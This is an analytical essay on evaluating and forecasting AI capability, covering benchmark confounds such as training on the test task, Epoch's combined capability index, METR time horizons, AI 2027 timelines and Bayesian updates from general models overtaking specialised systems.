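Changing a question's format can reveal more than changing its wording. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested models on two older question sets in two formats. When the questions were multiple choice, models trained after November 2023 clearly outperformed earlier models trained with the same amount of computation. That advantage disappeared when the researchers instead measured which answer each model gave the highest probability, without showing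 it the list of options. Practice at multiple choice explains this better than memorisation of the questions, which should have helped in both formats.

Removing tools shows how much of a score depended on them, as with the coding agents that had to fold proteins without databases. But choosing and using tools well is a general skill, and removing the tools takes that skill out of the test. It is therefore also useful to keep the tools and harness and replace the model. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored far below GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with similar memory settings.

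Equal computation is hard to arrange because testers could equalise money, time, attempts or arithmetic operations, and each choice favours a different system. A general model also costs vastly more to train than a specialist, but that cost is spread over thousands of tasks, so charging all of it to one test would be unreasonable. The most practical approach is to run both systems at several budgets and plot score against cost. If the general model leads at every budget, that is stronger evidence of a rise in general capability than if it leads only when given seventy times the specialist's budget.

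### Giving every system the same data

The most informative control, and the one testers use least, is to compare the general model with a specialist trained on the same domain data. If the general model still does better, its advantage must come from something other than that data. Nobody outside the leading companies can run this comparison on those companies' models, because the training data are secret. Researchers have come closest by giving many public models the same extra training before testing them.

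Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers then trained every model further, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K, and the gaps shrank to about half a point. They also recreated the original gaps by giving the extra training to only some of the older models.

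Most of the apparent progress therefore came from preparing for that type of test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task" and distinguish it from cheating. It doesn't require any test answers to leak, so a check for contamination would have missed it.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to reasoning in mathematics. Published scores put models that developers had fine-tuned (trained further) for reasoning 27 points above the base model they started from, on average. Wang and Heckel gave all of them the same preparation:

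1. The model practises by reinforcement learning on one problem with a known answer, which teaches it the format.
2. It then practises on the test problems without their answers. It writes several solutions to each and earns a reward when a solution agrees with the majority.

The gap had almost disappeared afterwards. A model trained on problems without answers could still overfit to them, so Wang and Heckel repeated the exercise with half of the problems held back. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

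They conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. That goes a little too far, because the preparation is itself reinforcement learning and may have given the base model some of the ability that the other models already had. The experiment does show that this ability took little training to acquire, which is a reason not to treat a 27-point lead as a major advance. However, one group of models, trained on the output of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, kept its lead even after all the models had the same preparation.

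A theoretical result also supports this control. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a mathematical analysis of how developers compete for rankings, proves that under mild conditions a benchmark ranks models by their underlying quality if testers tune every model first. Current benchmarks lack that property and reward developers for strategic training.

All of this evidence comes from public models, most of them far smaller than the leading ones. It also comes from comparing general models with each other, not with specialised systems. A full test in theorem proving would mean training a specialised prover on all the mathematics that Claude Opus 5 has seen, then giving both the same new problems.

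### Do scores on different tests rise together?

A rise in general capability should improve scores on many tests at once, and scores do move together. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Models that do well on tests in one subject therefore tend to do well in others too.

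Epoch AI uses this pattern to combine dozens of benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, then fits these values so that the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))) matches the actual scores as closely as possible. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model ten points more capable should score 73%. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

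The single number does not capture every difference between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of the rest. The first component had positive weights on every benchmark listed and captured about half of the variation. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest were all Claude models.

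Later figures fit that pattern. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude models do better on software than their overall index predicts, although the shortfall in mathematics had shrunk to a point or less for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 for software. Differences this small call for caution because Fable 5.1's overall index was 164 in Lee's comparison but 166 in Mantell and Stewart's October bulletin in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Epoch's values can shift whenever new data arrive.

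The finding of one dominant dimension is older than the index. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found it in 77 base models from 21 families. Within each family, a model's position on this dimension rose linearly with the logarithm of its training compute. They could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from simpler tests and weaker models. A specialised skill would not normally be predictable in that way, so this was good evidence that agent skills depended on broader ability, at least among models of that time.

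Studies from 2026 agree on the pattern. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard with four benchmarks meant to represent paid work. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, examined a much smaller group of models over time. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested public models after giving them all the same training for each benchmark.

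| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variation on the main dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhang and colleagues, after equal training | 61 | 24 | 86% |

The percentages depend on which models and tests a researcher includes. A sample of models from 2019 to 2026 will show strong correlations across almost any set of tests, because the oldest models do badly on all of them.

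Zhu also tested whether the four economic benchmarks measure something distinct. They did not form a separate factor by the rule Zhu had fixed in advance. One overall average explained 77% of the variation in models' scores on an economic benchmark, and three dimensions explained 81%, but this improvement disappeared with another family of prediction methods. A single average therefore predicts most of the variation in scores even on tests of paid work, but it probably leaves out some of what they measure.

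### Shared ability or shared priorities

The correlations have two explanations, which Epoch calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and every developer works on all of them.

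Scores in two subjects can rise together either because training in one helps with the other or because developers train more on both. Suppose skill at tax law and skill at chemistry are unrelated. Three developers spend one, two and three million dollars on training for each subject, and their models score 20, 40 and 60 on both tests. The scores correlate perfectly, although training in one subject never helped with the other. A model trained only on tax law would reveal this, because its chemistry score would not improve, but few companies want to sell such a model.

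Adjusting for release date does not solve the problem. Zhu found that this adjustment reduced the main factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change. Whatever the true figure, the remaining correlation could still come from priorities, since a rich company can outspend a poor one on every subject in the same month. The adjustment also removes real progress, because later models are better partly due to gains in general capability.

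Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping internet text and that developers optimise for known benchmarks. Krakauer also found that the main dimension's share fell from 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived. The drop would fit a move towards specialisation, but four models are too few to support any conclusion.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 4,000 public models, provides better evidence that training choices matter. The identity of a model's submitter explained about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture did. Hardy and colleagues warn against treating this as the effect of particular people, because submitters' models differ in documentation as well as in training.

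Zhang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on the other side. When they gave every model the same preparation, the common dimension became stronger, though it should have weakened if it were only a product of unequal preparation. Two benchmarks ranked an average pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before the extra training and about 88% afterwards. Models that learned one task well tended to learn the others well, which is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence than a raw score is. However, the models had at most 14 billion weights and differed greatly in size, so the result may be weaker evidence about leading models, which are all very large.

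Epoch suggests that tests of unusual abilities could help decide between the explanations, because developers are less likely to have trained for them. Results so far are mixed. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) describes a complex board game in which models struggled to learn from experience. Models of similar general strength differed enormously on bacterial protein sequences, which is the clearest evidence against a single ability. Outsiders cannot tell how unusual a game is to a model without knowing its training data, and this weakens the favourable result from Slay the Spire more than the unfavourable ones.

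This makes the last column in the table of cases weaker evidence. If developers work on everything at once, unrelated scores will often rise even when no ability carries over from one task to another. Suppose the probability of such a rise is 0.95 given a general improvement and 0.8 without one. Seeing the rise would then increase the forecaster's probability in the earlier example only from 33% to 37%. A rise on a task that the developer demonstrably ignored would be much stronger evidence.

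### When a specialist's lead hides a general advance

Conversely, a specialist's lead does not show that general models have failed to improve. Stockfish would almost certainly beat any language model at chess whether or not the model had improved generally. If the probability of a Stockfish win is 0.99 when the model has improved and 0.999 when it has not, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the result changes the odds of improvement by less than 1%.

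Low-compute or restrictive test conditions can produce the same illusion on tests that a general model could win. GPT-5.1 loses most of its chess strength with reasoning switched off, and GPT-5 solved about a third fewer controller problems when it had to use the specialised solvers' notation. If a tester had used only the worse conditions, the results would have reflected those conditions more than the models' abilities.

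Unfamiliarity with a task has a similar effect. Wang and Heckel examined a benchmark in which a model has to diagnose patients from their history, physical examination, laboratory tests and scans. Base models scored poorly before preparation. After the same brief preparation as in the mathematics experiment, without a separate set of training cases, one was about as accurate as human doctors. A specialised model trained on thousands of such cases would have led by a wide margin in the original test, and most of that lead could have disappeared after very little work on the general model.

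To guard against this error, testers can run the general model at an expensive setting as well as a cheap one, with the tools a normal user would have, and publish both scores and their costs. They should also compare each general model with its predecessor under fixed conditions, because general capability can rise visibly long before a general model overtakes a specialised system. In automated planning, for example, GPT-5 overtook only the weakest of the three specialised planners, but it solved ten times as many tasks as GPT-4.1.

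## What the cases imply for forecasts of transformative AI

If forecasters decide that an overtaking reflects a general rise in capability, how much closer they think it puts transformative AI depends on how they think AI progress works. Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Eric Drexler each described how they thought it works before today's models existed, and the histories of AI in games, programming, mathematics and protein research provide evidence about all four views.

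### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky and the economist Hanson argued in 2008 about how suddenly AI would surpass people. Hanson thought that broad ability would need a large number of separate tools, which many organisations would improve gradually. To estimate the pace, he asked AI researchers how far their subfields had moved towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10%. At that pace, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

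If Hanson was right, general models should overtake specialised solvers one field at a time, after separate work on each. Protein sequences fit this prediction, since only models that apparently trained on large numbers of these sequences can continue them. Programming, planning and olympiad mathematics fit less well, because a few general models now match or beat specialised systems in all three, though possibly after separate training on each.

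Hanson's extrapolation has done worse than his general picture. A planning researcher in 2015 could not have predicted from the field's rate of progress that a language model would outscore its best planners about ten years later. The improvement came from outside the subfield, so a survey of subfields was likely to miss it.

Yudkowsky expected a few general insights to account for most of the progress toward transformative AI. In 2017 he cited as evidence AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program that preceded AlphaZero, because it had beaten earlier versions of AlphaGo that learned from human games. Hanson replied that success at one game could not show how many tools a broadly capable system would need.

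If Yudkowsky's view is right, general models should overtake specialised systems in different fields at around the same time, with little work on each field. The timing fits in many cases. Developers learned in 2024 to train models to reason at length, and within two years general models had overtaken at least some specialised systems in programming contests, grid puzzles and planning. But the companies spent enormous sums and probably trained heavily on some of these fields, so the timing is only modest evidence that a few insights were responsible.

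### Christiano and Drexler

Christiano expects that before an AI does something very well, another AI will do it slightly less well. He made this precise in 2018 by predicting that world output will complete a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. If he is right, a series of near misses should come before one kind of system overtakes the other, and a careful observer could extrapolate from them.

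Most of the cases show progress through intermediate stages. The Codeforces ratings of OpenAI's models rose in several steps, and even the rapid rise on ARC-AGI-3 had intermediate stages. Protein folding was more abrupt, because AlphaFold ended a decade of little progress on CASP's hardest targets within two rounds. Christiano has acknowledged that jumps are more likely where few people are competing for large rewards, which describes protein folding before 2018 fairly well.

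Gradual progress can still be fast. According to a summary quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano currently sees a one in three chance that, on the present path, superintelligence could within a year be powerful enough to overthrow the government.

Drexler argued in 2019 that broad capability could come from a large collection of specialised AI services, including services that develop new ones. General models would then have little need to beat specialists, because they could use or build them. Claude's work with protein-design software and GPT-5.6 Sol's 189 SAT solvers are close to what Drexler described. One set of weights can now earn full marks at the mathematics olympiad and also do office work, which fits his account less well.

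### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used no test scores as inputs. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when somebody would be able to pay for it. The calculation ran roughly as follows:

1. Estimate how much computation the human brain performs. Cotra's central figure was about 10^15 operations per second.
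2. Convert this into a training requirement in several ways. The lowest anchor assumed that training needs about as much computation as a brain performs while a person grows up. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so this gives 10^24 operations. The highest anchor, about 10^41, counted all the computation in animal nervous systems over evolution. Others started from the amount of data that neural networks need.
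3. Give each anchor a weight.
4. Project hardware prices, better algorithms and spending, and find the year in which the largest training run meets the requirement.

Her median was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040. Developers had passed the lowest anchor by 2023 without producing transformative AI, so that anchor was evidently too low. The report was about training one large, broadly capable model, so Stockfish's rating or AlphaFold's accuracy would not have changed any of its main inputs.

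### METR's time horizons

Many forecasters now start from time horizons, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in March 2025. METR pays skilled people to complete a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, a model with horizon h succeeds at a task that takes people time t with probability

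1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The probability of success is 50% when the task length t equals the horizon h, and b sets how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when METR published the measure, had a horizon of about one hour at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%.

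METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If that rate continued, the horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours in nine or ten months and a working year of 2,000 hours in just under two years.

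The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

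In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could complete nearly all of METR's tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to her guess, but it is based on different tasks.

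In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (July 2026), the podcaster Rob Wiblin gives further reasons for caution. The tasks are clearly specified software work, which is probably what AI does best, and the people METR timed were new to the code. An employee who knew it well might need only a tenth of the time on some tasks. A 50% success rate also hides large differences between tasks. By METR's rule of thumb, a model always completes about a third of the tasks at its horizon, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Retrying would help only with the tasks it sometimes completes, so a company could not hand all the work to the model.

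Data from inside AI companies give much shorter horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI with estimates extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Gaps this large would delay any forecast that requires a particular horizon on real work. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 means a delay of about 18 months, or longer if real-world horizons are growing more slowly, as Naam reports for OpenAI.

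### AI 2027 and its successor

The best-known forecast built on time horizons accompanied AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task the company's best engineer could do, 30 times as fast. Five percent of the company's computers would also have to be enough to run 30 copies of the AI for every human research engineer.

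Their first method extended METR's trend from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Jurkovic's central estimate of the required horizon was about 250 hours, or 1,000 times as long. Reaching it takes ten doublings, or 45 months at a steady rate and 29 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland's central estimate was ten years of work, which would take 73 months at the steady rate and 37 with shrinking doubling times. Both forecasters gave shrinking doubling times a probability of at least 40%. These calculations leave out their allowances for cost, speed and AI's own contribution to research.

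The second method began with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated when AI would roughly match the best human on these tasks, then added time for each way real work is harder. Lifland added six months for working without outside feedback and three months for handling large codebases.

In April 2025 the two methods gave medians of 2027 or 2028. Lifland's overall median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, while three professional forecasters gave 2033. A month later, Lifland moved the medians of his two models to 2029 and 2030. The forecasters also found that a mistake in their code had exaggerated how much early AI systems would speed up research, changing the median by about nine months.

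The AI Futures Model replaced the forecast in December 2025 and pays more attention to how AI speeds up research after coding is automated. Its developers called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, a METR researcher later published a simplified version of the model, which forecasts 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

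### Does a specialist's record belong in these models?

Forecasters should generally leave specialised solvers out of time-horizon trend lines. The chess engine Stockfish can find moves that no person would find in a month, but it fails at every one-minute task outside chess, so it has no meaningful time horizon. Adding its results to METR's chart would make AI look either far ahead of people or useless, depending on the tasks chosen.

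Specialised systems are relevant to one estimate in the AI 2027 forecast, the time a general AI would need to learn the particular work of an AI company. Lifland estimated 1.7 months and Jurkovic 0.4, because developers can usually fine-tune a model for a new use quickly. OpenAI's o1-ioi supports these short estimates, since a modest amount of contest training and a selection procedure raised o1's rating considerably. RNA folding does not support them, because even the specialists still had too little data after years of effort. The estimates are therefore reasonable for coding at a company with millions of records of its own work, but not for fields without such records.

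General models can also use specialised systems as tools. A forecast of economic impact should count this use, but a forecast of the general model's own ability should not.

### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% probability to short timelines, meaning transformative AI within ten years, and 70% to longer ones. The forecaster is waiting to see whether a general model overtakes the best specialised solver in some field. The table shows how several possible observations would change the 30% under Bayes' rule. All the numbers are illustrative.

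| Observation | Probability if timelines are short | Probability if they are longer | New probability of short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking by the expected date | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% |
| No overtaking by that date | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Overtaking surprisingly early | 0.5 | 0.1 | 68% |
| Early overtaking, but after heavy training on the field | 0.5 | 0.4 | 35% |

In the first row, 0.3 × 0.9 is 0.27 and 0.7 × 0.6 is 0.42, so the probability of short timelines rises from 30% to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or 39%. The update is small because the forecaster expected the overtaking whether timelines were short or long. An early overtaking changes the forecast more because it would be rare if timelines were long. Applying both rows to one event would count the same evidence twice, since an early overtaking has also happened by the expected date.

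The last row describes the same early overtaking, but adds that the developer trained heavily on that field. An early win would then be nearly as likely under longer timelines, so most of the update disappears. Christiano's planned update on an olympiad gold implies a likelihood ratio of about two, between the first row's 1.5 and the third row's 5.

Anyone who would shorten a forecast when one kind of system overtakes another must also be willing to lengthen it when an expected overtaking doesn't happen. Forecasters easily forget this because non-events don't make headlines. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) is a good example of this practice. Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case for horizons of eight hours by August 2025, and reconsidered the forecast when that jump didn't happen.

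### How predictable were the benchmarks?

How surprising it is when one kind of system overtakes the other depends on how well people can predict test scores. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less, and half of the group expected machines that could outperform workers at every task by 2030.

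| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, computer security | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

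The forecasters were nearly exact on two tests and 20 points too low on Cybench. Their forecasts for software repair and mathematics deserve less credit, because OpenAI announced much higher scores for o3 while the survey was open. Still, people who follow the trends could predict most scores fairly well a year ahead, so most overtakings on such tests belong in the first row of the previous table.

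People with short timelines were no more accurate than people with longer ones. Epoch AI points out that two forecasters can expect the same scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Its example is Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. If both camps predict the same benchmark results, those results can do little to show which is right, so evidence about how test scores translate into work is more useful.

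### From contests to work

AI's progress in mathematics led the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to change his forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicted that AI would be as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He noted that models had gone from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026.

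Patel accepts that AI has been better at solving well-defined problems than at asking new questions, but thinks this matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know which training recipe works, and it can find out by trying many. Persistence and wide knowledge of existing ideas might be enough for that.

The argument is reasonable for AI research but does not extend to most jobs, as Patel recognises. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says it is "totally wrong" to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities. His forecast depends on AI researchers automating their own work first and then using that automation to fix such weaknesses.

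According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, puts the first probability above 50%. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam and fold laundry at about human speed by the end of 2027, so his later date does not come from doubts about benchmarks. He evidently thinks much work will remain after such results, so another case of a general model overtaking a specialised system would not easily refute his forecast.

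Epoch AI tested general models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026 with 65% of the available marks. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra was at 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

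Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are about level on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks but 17 points apart on this test, so the index evidently fails to measure something that employers need. The test comes from one small organisation whose work is unusual, but its tasks are closer to a job than olympiad problems are. The results suggest that transfer occurs but is incomplete.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who study the limits of AI, would expect slow economic change even if models met Epoch's standard. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between advances in AI methods, useful products, and the changes organisations make to use those products. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes are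 dangerous. They also argue that professional exams are poor evidence about jobs, since practising law involves different tasks from answering bar exam questions.

Revenue is the best evidence so far against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. The three companies in the survey were earning revenue at nearly twice the rate a group of AI enthusiasts had forecast. But $30.4 billion a year is only about 0.03% of world output, so rapid growth in sales is compatible with decades of adjustment. AI companies could, however, avoid most of the delay within their own research departments, where managers are eager to use the technology and need few outside permissions. The argument is therefore weakest against the route Patel describes.

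### Overtakings in AI research

If AI overtakes people at AI research, that is evidence about the pace of progress, and it probably also makes later AI systems arrive sooner. Overtaking people at chess does not have this second effect, so forecasters should give it less weight.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the research AI speeds up. Suppose AI makes half of the work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that took 100 days now takes 55, so research goes only 1.8 times as fast. Faster coding alone is therefore not enough for a large speedup, and forecasters also want to know whether AI can choose good experiments.

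*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this with eight new research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent carried them out, so programming skill had little effect on the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours of computation on one graphics chip. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

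Researchers compared how much computation a model and an expert needed to reach the same result. If the expert needed 40 hours of computation and the model needed 20, the model scored 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and an average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts. Models' scores on this efficiency measure have doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. The quality of the final results, regardless of the computation used, has not accelerated in the same way and doubles about every 15 months.

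The tasks are new and private, so contamination is unlikely, and the general model competed against strong human competitors rather than a neglected program. But every task could be scored quickly and reliably. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, efficiency fell by about half for both models they tested, although with so few tasks the drop could have been chance. They also classified 540 of the models' submissions and found no newly invented components. They found none in the human submissions either, so the tasks may not have required one.

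Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Model with Kokotajlo's settings. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the probability of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent rate will continue, that small experiments are a good guide to the huge ones companies run, and that choosing which problems to study will improve just as quickly.

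Three results give good reason to doubt that last assumption. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with 50% for chance and an estimated 77% for other human researchers. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that people in the same fields later wrote. The agents found the general directions more easily than the concrete approaches, and fell well short of the human researchers overall. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

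Evidence from inside the companies is more direct but harder to check. Patel reports that, after three months of access to Anthropic, METR concluded that progress there on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A doubling of research speed would justify a larger change to a forecast than any contest result, but outsiders cannot yet examine why METR believes it happened.
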